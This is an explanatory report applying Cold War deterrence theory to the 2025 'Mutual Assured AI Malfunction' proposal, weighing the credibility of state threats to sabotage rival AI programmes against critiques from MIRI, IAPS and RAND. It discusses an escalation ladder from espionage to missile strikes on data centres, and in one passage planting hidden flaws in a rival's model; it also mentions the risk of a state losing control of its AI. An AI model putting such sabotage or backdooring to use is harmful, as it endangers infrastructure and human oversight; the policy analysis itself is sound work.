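# The credibility of threats to sabotage a rival's AI programme

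## What makes a threat credible

A threat is credible when its target believes that the threatener can and will carry it out. Strategists worked hardest on this problem during the Cold War, when each superpower tried to deter the other by threatening a war that would have ruined both. According to *Calculating Credibility* (2006), a review of two books on the subject, no problem in Cold War deterrence was more important or more disturbing than credibility. Deterrence depended on credible threats, but it was hard to see how a state could make a threat of retaliation believable when the other side could retaliate in turn.

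The same difficulty now arises over artificial intelligence. A state may come to see a rival's AI programme as a danger to its survival because the programme could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter rivals from pursuing superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their programmes, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If the rival carries on regardless, the government that made the threat must either accept the programme or attack it and risk a war. It may well choose to accept the programme, even if the threat was sincere. The American economist Thomas Schelling described this pattern in ordinary diplomacy. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, he wrote that nations sometimes bluffed, but that they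 also made threats sincerely and then changed their minds "when the chips were down".

In this report, the threatening state is the government that threatens sabotage, and the target state is the one whose AI programme it threatens. Deterrence means persuading another party not to act by convincing it that the act would bring it too much harm or be too unlikely to succeed. The threatening state draws a red line, the act that will trigger its response, and does nothing more unless the line is crossed. In the Cold War case that *Credible Commitments* describes, the United States could warn that it would answer an attack on Western Europe with all its forces, including nuclear weapons, and would then have to act only if the Soviet Union invaded. Compellence, Schelling's word, means using a threat to make another party stop or reverse something it is already doing. Either kind of threat needs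 an assurance, the promise that the target will not be harmed if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives a person a reason to stand still only if he believes he won't be shot for standing still.

Threats also differ in what they put at risk. Denial threatens to make the unwanted act fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Punishment threatens harm beyond the act itself, such as economic sanctions, so that even a successful aggressor ends up worse off. Both examples come from *Refining MAIM* (2025), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, applies deterrence theory to the sabotage proposal. Ruining a rival's AI project is denial, while attacking assets unrelated to AI is punishment, which MIRI considers much more likely to set off uncontrolled escalation.

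A credible threat requires both capability, the means to carry it out, and will, the readiness to accept the consequences of doing so. Schelling illustrates the difference with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who walks past the London police with explosives in his coat and a detonator in his hand. The chemist explains that the explosives protect him only because the police believe he would blow himself up.

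### Reasoning backwards from a threat that has failed

Most governments cannot pass for Conrad's chemist, and their opponents will try to work out what they would do. A small game shows how.

A threat of sabotage can be modelled as a game between a target and a threatener. The target moves first and either holds back its AI programme or goes ahead with it. If it goes ahead, the threatener either does nothing or strikes, and a strike hurts both of them. The target prefers going ahead unpunished to holding back, and prefers holding back to being struck. The threatener would most like the target to hold back. If the target goes ahead, the threatener would rather do nothing than strike, because striking would add to the harm it has already suffered.

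The target reasons backward from the end of the game. It expects that once the threat has failed, the threatener will prefer to let the matter pass, so the target goes ahead. A warning beforehand does not alter this, because it does not change what the threatener will prefer at the last step. Schelling (1980) analyses a game of this form in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. The result reverses if the threatener can bind itself to strike and the target knows it. Going ahead would then lead to the target's worst outcome, so the target holds back and the strike never happens.

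In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) built a formal model in which one state makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand of another without knowing how willing the other is to fight. Before the demand, the second state can announce anything it likes. In the equilibria Fearon could solve, the announcement changed neither the demand nor the risk of war. A state that dreads war has good reason to make the same announcement as one that does not, so its opponent learns nothing from it.

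A threat's credibility therefore depends on whether, once the threat has failed, the threatener would do better to strike than to put up with what the target has done. For some threats the answer is obvious. Schelling remarks that nobody seems to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that the Americans would defend France. As a first approximation, he draws the line at the national border, since threats to defend the homeland are credible even when unspoken, while a country has to work to make threats to fight abroad credible. Sabotaging a foreign AI programme is an act abroad, although advocates of such a threat would reply that the programme endangers their own country too.

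If a rival's superintelligence would mean permanent subordination, a state has a stronger reason to strike the rival's programme. But the rival values its programme on the same grounds, so it has more reason to retaliate, and the war that a strike may start becomes worse. As the stakes rise, the harm expected from letting the programme run may not grow faster than the harm expected from that war. High stakes may also make the target harder to deter. MIRI argues that a state which expects to dominate the world if it succeeds, or to be subjugated if a rival does, has an extraordinarily strong motive to press on, and that the prospect of mere delay probably would not stop it. MIRI adds that uncertainty about all of this could make leaders cautious, or could lead them to assume the worst and rush into risks.

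In principle, a threat can deter even if carrying it out would harm the threatener, provided the target believes it. Schelling calls this a paradox of deterrence. Pedestrians, for example, can stop trucks by walking in front of them, even though a collision would hurt them far more than the driver. The harm a war would do to the threatener weakens a threat of sabotage because it gives the target a reason to doubt the threat, and the classic answers to the credibility problem are all attempts to remove that reason.

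### Binding oneself

The oldest way to make a threat credible is commitment, which means taking a step that makes backing down impossible or damaging. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy can no longer count on it to do so. Schelling's modern example is the garrison of West Berlin, about 7,000 Americans in an Allied force of 12,000, surrounded by Soviet-controlled territory. They could not have held the city. "Bluntly, they can die", he writes, and their deaths would have forced Washington to keep fighting. That left Moscow with the last decision, whether to start a fight that the Americans could not avoid.

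States can also commit themselves by law or by ceremony. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to treat any order to stop as false. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on the defence of Formosa (Taiwan). On Schelling's reading, its intended audience was chiefly China and the Soviet Union, and declaring the American obligation strengthened it.

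Loopholes undo commitments. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Western powers could interpret their obligation to the whole city as not requiring them to knock the wall down, and they did. Opponents can also get around a commitment with salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to trigger the response. And according to Schelling, a legislature that passed solemn resolutions about every small territory would make them all less credible.

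Threats of sabotage are hard to make credible in this way. The Berlin garrison worked because a Soviet advance would have run into it. A state that continues to train AI models does not set off a clash by doing so, because the threatening state's hackers and bombers act only when ordered to. The threatening state therefore still has to decide whether to carry out its threat, a decision that a state trying to commit itself wants to avoid.

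In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) later sorted such moves into two kinds of costly signal, tying hands and sinking costs. Costly signals are actions that a state with no intention of fighting would hesitate to take. A leader ties hands by creating penalties that he will face only if he fails to follow through. The main example is audience costs, the political damage that voters or other domestic audiences inflict on a leader who makes a public threat and then retreats. A leader sinks costs by spending money at the outset that he cannot recover, for instance to mobilise troops.

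Tied hands change the last step of the backward reasoning, because retreat now hurts the sender more than it did. Sunk costs in their pure form leave that step unchanged and only show the target that the sender cared enough to incur them. Real military moves mix the two. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation must be paid for whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war, so it both sinks costs and ties hands. Leaders do not bluff in equilibrium in models with only one of these mechanisms, but they can bluff in Slantchev's model, which combines them, so mobilisation is less conclusive evidence of resolve.

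Revealing a capability to a rival can make it less effective. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, the Japanese government had reason to think its forces were better than Russia believed. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct Russia's view by talking, because Russia would have had no reason to believe an announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

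### Leaving something to chance

Schelling's second answer is that the threatener need not claim he will certainly act. If one person in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, so that it might tip over whether he wants it to or not, the other may well start rowing. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener creates a real risk of disaster that neither side fully controls, and the target can end the risk by complying. Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of such risks. Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery on the way down, so a person can fall despite his best efforts and drag down anyone roped to him.

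The arithmetic shows why a smaller threat can be better. In the game above, let each player's best outcome be worth 1 and its second-best 0, and let a strike be worth −X to the target and −Y to the threatener. Suppose the threatener can commit to striking with probability π if the target goes ahead. Going ahead is worth (1 − π) − πX to the target and holding back is worth 0, so the target holds back whenever π is greater than 1/(1 + X). Let P be the chance that the threat fails for a reason unrelated to π, such as a garbled message or a misjudged opponent. The threat is worth (1 − P) − PπY to the threatener, compared with 0 for making no threat.

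With illustrative values of X = 4, Y = 9 and P = 0.2, any π above 0.2 deters the target. Threatening a strike with certainty (π = 1) is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 to the threatener, who would do better to make no threat. Threatening a one-in-four chance of a strike is worth 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, so that threat is worth making. The calculation assumes that the chance of failure does not depend on the size of the threat, which Schelling calls a somewhat special assumption. If some opponents yield only to large threats, a smaller threat will not deter them.

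Applied to sabotage, the idea implies that even a modest attack on a rival's data centres would both do damage and raise the chance of a much larger war, as Schelling says of limited war. The target might fear that added risk more than the damage. But the threatening state would run the same risk, which must be real for the threat to frighten anyone. The risk is also less mechanical than the arithmetic suggests. In later work on nuclear brinkmanship, McDermott attributes much of it to leaders themselves, who differ in their tolerance for risk and in their emotional self-control. Seibt, who applies Schelling's idea to an American defence of Taiwan, finds merit in it but calls it precarious because it relies on the calculations and assumptions of Chinese leaders.

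An escalation ladder is a more orderly way of building up risk. The term, which the strategist Herman Kahn developed in a 1965 book, means a series of hostile actions, each more severe than the last. For a threat to sabotage AI, the low rungs would be covert interference and the high ones open military attack. MIRI sees two advantages in this approach. The target gets repeated chances to back down, and the threatening state can show its determination gradually until the target takes it seriously. The weakness is that the threatening state must make a new decision at each rung. A target that can live with the lower rungs will therefore use the same backward reasoning as before to judge whether its opponent would really climb to the top ones.

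### Past behaviour, or present power and interests

A state that makes a threat, is defied and does nothing may not be believed the next time. Schelling thought that this concern largely explained American policy. He argued in *The Art of Commitment* that commitments are interdependent, so the United States had to react in one place or the Soviets would not believe that it would react in another. Fearon offers a rationale for this. A government knows how willing it is to fight but its opponents do not, so it may fight over something minor to influence what they infer. Fearon notes that some explain the American wars in Korea and Vietnam this way, and he applies the same logic to small nations that fight a losing war to show that they are hard to subjugate.

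The political scientist Daryl Press tested the belief that credibility depends on reputation and rejected it. For his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, he used American and British archives to find out how officials judged Soviet threats in the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats in those years and then backed down. If the belief were right, Western officials should have taken each new threat less seriously, but Press found that Soviet credibility grew. Officials looked at the balance of power at the time and the interests at stake, and gave little weight to the Soviet record, even while they worried constantly about their own. *The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) reports the same pattern for the 1930s. German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed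 them once it had shifted.

Press's cases are few, and all involve European or Atlantic powers that had studied one another's armies for years. Their evidence weighs against the view that a state must fight now to be believed later. For AI sabotage, Press's theory would mean that a government that had tolerated a rival's earlier advances could still make a believable threat if it had the power to carry it out and a substantial interest in doing so. But the theory requires the target to judge both. Tanks and missiles can be counted, at least roughly, while the ability to cripple a foreign AI project is much harder to observe, as is the value a government places on stopping one. A target with so little information might rely on past behaviour instead, and Press's cases do not settle whether it would.

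### Why a rising rival invites attack

Fearon's work on the causes of war gives a reason why the threatening state's will, which has so far looked like the weak point, might be strong. War harms both sides, so there should always be some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. One reason states miss it is private information, as in the Japanese case. Another is what Fearon calls a commitment problem, in which a bargain exists but at least one party would have an incentive to break it later, and no authority stands above states to enforce it.

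A shift in power creates a commitment problem. Suppose state A is growing stronger and state B is not. A would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, because the promise might save it from attack while it is still weak. But B has no reason to believe the promise, because once A is strong it can demand more, and B will have to give way. B may therefore choose a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later even though the rival is not about to attack.

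Fearon models this over many periods. In each period, the two states, A and B, divide something worth 1, and each values the next period's gains at a fraction δ of the current period's. A would win a war with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability p₂ from tomorrow onwards, and the winner takes everything from then on. If war costs B an amount c, B prefers to attack immediately when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

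In an example of this condition, again with invented values, δ is 0.9, so the whole future is worth 10, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8. War reduces B's payoff by 1. If B fights now, it has an even chance of a prize worth 10, so its expected payoff is 5 minus 1, or 4. If B keeps the peace, A can offer it at most the whole value of the first period, which is 1. After that, A will take nine-tenths of each period's value, because B would accept the remaining tenth rather than fight a stronger opponent. That remaining share is worth 0.9 to B today. Peace therefore brings B at most 1.9, less than the 4 it expects from war, so B attacks, although both states would have been better off under a bargain that A could not make binding.

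In this account, B acts less from fear of a future attack than from fear of "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. Fearon illustrates the point with 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing military power would let it press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon adds that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so the preventive motive made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

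Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism underlies the other commitment problems on Fearon's list: pre-emptive attacks when striking first brings an advantage, and disputes over sources of power, such as strategic territory. An AI programme might raise all of these problems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the approach to advanced AI.

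This result has mixed implications for credibility. A state with a real preventive motive would want to strike when the moment came, so it would need no artificial commitment to make its threat credible. But Fearon's condition still includes the cost of war, and his model treats war as a gamble that one side wins, whereas a nuclear exchange might leave nothing to win. In the model, B attacks now partly because it cannot credibly threaten to fight later. If B could bind itself to fight when A makes its larger demands, it would keep its bargaining power and would not need to attack today. Fearon's one alternative is for the rising state to hand over or limit the sources of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let others make compensating gains in territory.

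### Stopping something that has already begun

The best-known Cold War threats were meant to deter actions that had not yet happened, but AI programmes are already running. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that deterring an opponent from continuing what he is already doing has some of the character of compellence. The threatening state can no longer set a trip wire and wait, because the programme advances while it waits. It has to make the first move or commit itself irrevocably to making one.

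A deterrent threat, which demands that the target not act, can be out of all proportion to what it protects, because it is not carried out if it succeeds. A compellent threat, which demands that the target stop or reverse something, often has to be put into effect before the target believes it and kept up until the target gives in. The threatening state must be able to bear the pain and danger for that long. It must also set a deadline that gives the target time to comply but is too soon to ignore. A compellent demand is harder to define than a deterrent one, because it has to specify how far the target must go back. A demand to stop work on superintelligence would have to specify which research, computers and models it covers.

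Advocates of a sabotage threat can answer that nobody has yet crossed their red line. Hendrycks gives the example of an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. A threat meant to prevent a step that nobody has taken is ordinary deterrence. This answer holds to the extent that the step is distinct. MIRI doubts that it is, because AI systems speed up AI research gradually and a state could approach the line without making any single move that plainly crosses it. On that view, the threatening state would end up trying to halt an activity already in progress, even if it had called its policy deterrence.

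Assurance is also harder when a threat demands that the target retreat rather than stay where it is. A target that stays behind a line can see each day that it isn't attacked, but one that must retreat a mile has to trust that there will be no demand for a second mile. Schelling adds that when compliance means sustained good behaviour, the threatener needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can renew. A halt to AI development requires this kind of compliance, since researchers who stop one year can start again the next. Fearon's problem then also arises for the target, because a state that gave up its programme would lose strength it might have used to resist the next demand.

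## The 2025 proposal to deter superintelligence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM as one part of a plan for governments facing rapid advances in AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. The rest of their plan is to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, and to stay competitive with other countries.

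Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a state watching a rival race towards superintelligence. If the rival builds it and keeps control of it, the rival may be able to develop weapons that nobody can match, an advantage they liken to that of the conquistadors over the Aztecs. If the rival loses control, the AI itself could endanger everyone. Both outcomes threaten the watching state's survival, so it can decide to stop the project without knowing which is likelier. Promises from the rival would help little, because even a well-meaning government could lose control of its AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that even a country's allies would have good reason for grave concern if it attempted an intelligence recursion.

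In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, doubt that any state will pull far ahead. They estimate that China was only about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, and they think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could become overwhelming once AI systems do the research themselves. A government's willingness to sabotage a rival depends heavily on which account it believes, since a state that expects to keep up has little reason to risk a war.

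Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because, in their view, it needs no treaty. Governments have both the motive and the means for sabotage as soon as they understand the stakes. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the data centres that train the most advanced models are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for AI chips are fragile. A state that bids for dominance must therefore assume that competitors will disable its project before it is finished. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney separates this prediction from the original paper's recommendation that states try to make the standoff more stable.

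Some formal work supports the prediction. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, although both would gain if neither did. In this model, cooperation brings the most economic growth, but both states end up sabotaging each other. If the model is right, neither state's willingness to sabotage is in doubt. But a state that expects to be sabotaged whatever it does gains nothing by holding back, so the threat does not deter it. Deterrence requires that the threatening state would strike if the target crossed the red line and would leave it alone otherwise.

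Hendrycks and colleagues add that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows of it, knows that the other knows, and so on. Otherwise the target might not expect an attack and so would not hold back. It might also misread a cyberattack on one AI project as the start of something larger and escalate needlessly. But readiness is hard to make known because a state that would never strike would also claim to be ready, as in Fearon's model.

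### From espionage to open war

The escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five broad rungs: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, kinetic attack (physical force, such as missiles) and broader hostilities.

Espionage is meant to go unnoticed. It shows the threatening state how far a rival's programme has got and where it is vulnerable, but does not slow the programme down. Stealing a trained model can also narrow the gap between the two countries, and a reader who defended MAIM in the comments below Wildeford and Delaney's essay counted such theft as a kind of sabotage. States spy on each other all the time, so the risk is low, and a target that discovers a spy learns almost nothing about whether the threatening state would go further.

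Covert sabotage makes a project fail or perform badly without revealing that anyone interfered. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. MIRI doubts that such interference would stay hidden for long, because developers measure a model's performance carefully throughout training. Once they noticed the damage, they could go back to an earlier version, losing some progress. Delaney argues that sabotage might achieve more if a rival planted hidden flaws in a model, or simply claimed to have done so, because the target might then not dare to use the model for military purposes. The risk stays moderate as long as the target cannot tell who was responsible.

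In an overt cyberattack, the threatening state gives up concealment to do more damage, for example by disrupting the equipment that keeps a data centre running. The target knows it has been attacked and will probably suspect one of a few countries. Delaney notes that states now treat cyberattacks as normal, which lowers the risk. But he warns that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the target might interpret the attack as larger than the attacker intended.

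A kinetic attack on a data centre would be impossible to hide. It could destroy buildings and chips that take a long time to replace, but it would also be an armed attack on another state's territory, and in the most important cases that state has nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such attacks probably unnecessary. Broader hostilities, the top rung, would extend to targets unrelated to AI. They amount to war and could hurt the target state far more than losing an AI project would.

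A state could take the milder measures at little risk, but these would hinder a determined rival least. Harsher measures could do much more, but the target has the most reason to doubt that the threatening state would use them. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how much the milder measures can achieve, and MIRI aims much of its criticism at that question.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

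David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on the proposal, drew up a checklist from the literature on deterrence. For a threat of sabotage to deter, seven things must hold:

1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The threatening state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. It has a credible capability to carry out the threat.
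5. It has a credible will to do so.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the target could gain.
7. The target takes costs and benefits into account when it decides.

MIRI finds the first three conditions the hardest to meet. A red line at fully autonomous AI research comes very late, and a rival might not have time to notice and respond before the developer has a decisive weapon. Moving the line earlier brings other problems. Training a model to be good at ordinary programming also makes it better at AI research, so no separate activity marks the approach to danger. Developers themselves cannot predict how capable their next model will be, and its abilities can keep growing after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits,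 likewise argues that MAIM depends on reliable observation and that this is harder than its proponents admit.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat works only if the state can tell whether the target has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell. The state could instead threaten something else that the target values, but that would be a much more aggressive policy.

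Poor observation also makes a government less willing to carry out its threat, because it would have to risk a war without being sure that its rival has begun a recursion. The rival can expect the government's leaders to hesitate.

MIRI argues that sabotage mostly delays AI programmes. After an attack on a training run, the target loses only the work done since its last sound copy of the model. A cyberattack meant to destroy hardware would have to reach different kinds of chips run by different organisations, which could shut their machines down before the damage spread. Even Stuxnet, which MIRI counts as a success, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach. Missiles and drones would also struggle to reach enough of the hardware, and they could not be used covertly. MIRI also reports that in a small number of tabletop exercises, sabotage slowed AI programmes without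 halting them.

A delay might still benefit the state that causes it. Delaney counts sabotage as having worked if it sets the American programme back by at least six months, and a country close behind could use that time to catch up. A state may therefore be willing to sabotage a rival even though the threat does not deter the rival. Such a threat meets MIRI's fifth condition, credible will, but fails the sixth, that the rival would lose more than it gains.

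MIRI's main conclusion, which it draws from the sixth condition, is that the threat would have to shift from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment. The proposal starts as denial, in which the target should hold back because its project would fail. MIRI reasons that this works only if failure is close to certain, and sabotage that causes delay leaves the target a good chance of succeeding later. To deter the target, the threatening state would therefore have to threaten further harm beyond the AI project, such as attacks on other assets or general hostilities.

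The move to punishment makes the threatening state's willingness to act more doubtful than it was at the start. Harm on that scale would give the target much stronger reasons to retaliate, so the threatening state would have more to lose by carrying out its threat. Threatening greater harm to meet the sixth condition therefore makes the fifth harder to meet. A government could avoid this dilemma only if some form of sabotage were both very effective and fairly safe to use.

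Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the proposal can be useful without stopping superintelligence. A threat tied to the intelligence recursion might push a rival towards less risky methods. The rival would also have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, leaving less for research. If it pressed on, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions and "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that sabotage only delays. But Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what the next steps are, and a rival deciding whether to press on would want to know whether they include an act of war. MIRI's seventh condition raises another doubt, because governments under domestic pressure, or afraid of holding back private companies that might win the race, may not weigh the danger calmly.

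### When the target threatens to hit back

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that the target can deter the sabotage. A state that attacks a rival's AI project must expect a response, and the target can announce in advance that the response will be severe. They cite the American nuclear posture review of 2018, which on their reading warned that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders considering a cyberattack on an American AI project would have to allow for that, and a missile strike on a data centre would be riskier still. Those leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

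Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could exploit this by committing itself to massive retaliation for any sabotage, protecting its AI projects from attack, and making it hard for others to judge how advanced those projects were. They call this strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The reader who defended MAIM below their essay accepted that a threat of all-out retaliation could subvert the arrangement. The reader called such a threat "effective hardening" and considered it a plausible but destabilising option.

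Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such objections judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation. Under mutual assured destruction during the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, and threatened to strike back if attacked. MAIM is a form of preemption, in which a state disables a project because it sees the project as an imminent threat. They compare this to US action against Iran's nuclear programme.

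The distinction makes it more believable, in one respect, that a state would be willing to carry out its threat. Nuclear retaliation does not undo the attack that provoked it, so a government might well decide against it when the time came. Sabotage could remove the danger or at least postpone it. In the game described earlier, the threatener prefers to do nothing at the last step. If a strike would prevent a greater harm, the threatener may prefer to strike, and the target can work that out. However, how much harm a strike prevents depends on capability. If sabotage usually delays a programme by some months, the threatening state gains those months and risks war in exchange.

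But the reply does not address the retaliation that worries Wildeford and Delaney most. Hendrycks and Khoja explain why the saboteur does not need to be able to retaliate, whereas Wildeford and Delaney's point about credibility is that the target can. Calling the sabotage preemption does not make retaliation less likely, because a government under attack cares little whether its attacker regards the attack as self-defence.

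Hendrycks and Khoja come closer to an answer when they say that MAIM does not depend on attribution. The chance of sabotage can discourage a state from investing in a project even if it would never learn who was responsible. Secrecy also protects the saboteur, since a target that does not know whom to blame cannot easily punish anyone. This answers much of the objection about retaliation for covert sabotage, but not for the open attacks higher on the escalation ladder. Secrecy also fits poorly with the demand that readiness to sabotage be common knowledge. If only two or three countries have both the motive and the means, and each has made its readiness well known, the target will have a short list of suspects and may act on suspicion.

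Fear of retaliation would deter some countries from sabotage more than others. A state with large AI projects would expose them to sabotage in return. Russia has less to lose, and Delaney suggests that it may have more reason than China to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing from the leaders. A threat from such a country would be easier to believe, but the country would also be harder to reassure because it fears being left behind.

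### Hundreds of targets and no obvious moment to strike

Within days of the proposal's publication, three researchers at the policy institute RAND questioned its feasibility and its effects on stability in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr has since restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

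This doubt about capability leads to a doubt about will. If only nuclear weapons could do enough damage, the threatening state would have to be ready to start a nuclear war over an AI programme, and few governments would believe that of another. Delaney describes how a nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere could destroy AI infrastructure across a whole country, with an electromagnetic pulse that could set AI development back by years. He offers this as a counterpoint to the claim that the United States could carry on despite sabotage, but it does not rebut Mazarr's main point, because it relies on nuclear weapons.

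Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute the number of targets. They describe the most advanced AI development as concentrated in a few very large and expensive facilities, which a state could disrupt by several means short of missiles. The number depends on what the attack has to accomplish. To interrupt one recursion, the threatening state might need to disable only the facilities where it was running. Mazarr's hundreds of targets look more realistic if the aim is to prevent the target from ever resuming, because the attacker would also have to deal with its other data centres, its chip supplies and its researchers. The RAND commentary argues that a target has little incentive to halt its programme, because it would lose about as much by halting as it would from sabotage.

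Mazarr's second objection is that there would be no obvious threshold at which to attack, because he expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly and over a long period, from "a thousand incremental steps". Intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. Each government would watch the other with growing suspicion, and the RAND researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck might also be able to prevent the strike, which would make the threat worthless when it was needed. Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience.

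Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could cause a war, but they attribute this danger to the race for superintelligence itself. They say that in most projections, recursive AI development takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence requires a precise red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive is sufficient, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly argues that it is unclear what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew there would be no response.

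These examples show that a state can deter without saying exactly where its red line lies. But in both, the target has good reason to expect a response to a serious enough act, because the act would be an attack on the deterring state or an intrusion into its airspace. Schelling placed threats to respond to such acts among the easiest to believe. Training an AI model on one's own territory is neither an attack nor an intrusion, and the target may doubt that any amount of training would lead to a strike. A vague red line does not remove that doubt. It could even help a government that never meant to strike, because nobody could show that it had let a violation pass.

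The power grid example also works against the proposal in a way that Hendrycks and Khoja do not discuss. They cite an American threat to retaliate for cyberattacks as an ambiguous but successful deterrent. Wildeford and Delaney cite much the same threat as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If vague warnings of retaliation have kept foreign states from attacking the power grid, they may also keep those states from attacking data centres.

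Ambiguity also does not help the leaders who must decide when to strike. Mazarr's objection applies to them at least as much as to the target. A leader who has deliberately left the red line vague must still decide when to act, with incomplete intelligence and advisers who may argue that it is safe to wait another month. Talks between governments, which Hendrycks and Khoja recommend as a supplement, could clarify each side's concerns over time, but they would not settle when to strike.

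### Whether norms would change

Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments currently regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. A state that attacked first would look like the aggressor, at home and abroad, which gives it another reason not to carry out the threat. The RAND commentary called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply those words instead to a bid for total dominance, and call sabotage in response self-defence.

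The 2025 proposal argues that norms about superintelligence are likely to adapt once national security officials grasp what it implies. It notes that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Once norms adapt, it argues, states would find it easy to justify sabotage to their own citizens and to other governments.

If that happened, it would strengthen leaders' will to carry out the threat, because they would still fear retaliation but no longer condemnation. But this is a forecast, and the nuclear comparison offers it limited support. The atomic bombings of 1945 had shown everyone what the weapons could do before the nuclear doctrine took shape, whereas a rival's superintelligence would have to alarm governments before it existed. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese thinking find no sense that a moment of profound disadvantage is approaching,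 and Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Delaney also suggests that attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

A change in norms would not remove the military danger. The target might accept that other states had a right to fear its programme and still retaliate, if only to discourage another attack.

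### What the lower rungs communicate

The reply that bears most directly on will concerns the escalation ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage show the target that it has crossed a line and that the threatening state is prepared to go further. Delaney makes the same point about China, whose many "final warnings" often led to nothing. An American government might take another Chinese warning for a bluff, but it would find a series of increasingly damaging attacks harder to dismiss.

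Early acts against a programme show resolve only if they are costly signals in Fearon's sense. Espionage and much of the preparation for a cyberattack are not. Hendrycks and Khoja argue elsewhere in their essay that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rivals and prepare disruptions, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. That supports their claim that states will have the means of sabotage ready, but it also means that a target that finds those preparations can learn little from them about a government's resolve.

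Covert sabotage has a different weakness as a message. If it succeeds completely, the target thinks its equipment failed or its engineers made a mistake. If the target detects the sabotage but cannot identify the saboteur, it does not know whose demands to meet. Secrecy protects the threatening state from retaliation but also prevents it from showing resolve, so Hendrycks and Khoja cannot rely on both advantages in the same operation. A government could claim responsibility privately, but it would then expose itself to retaliation.

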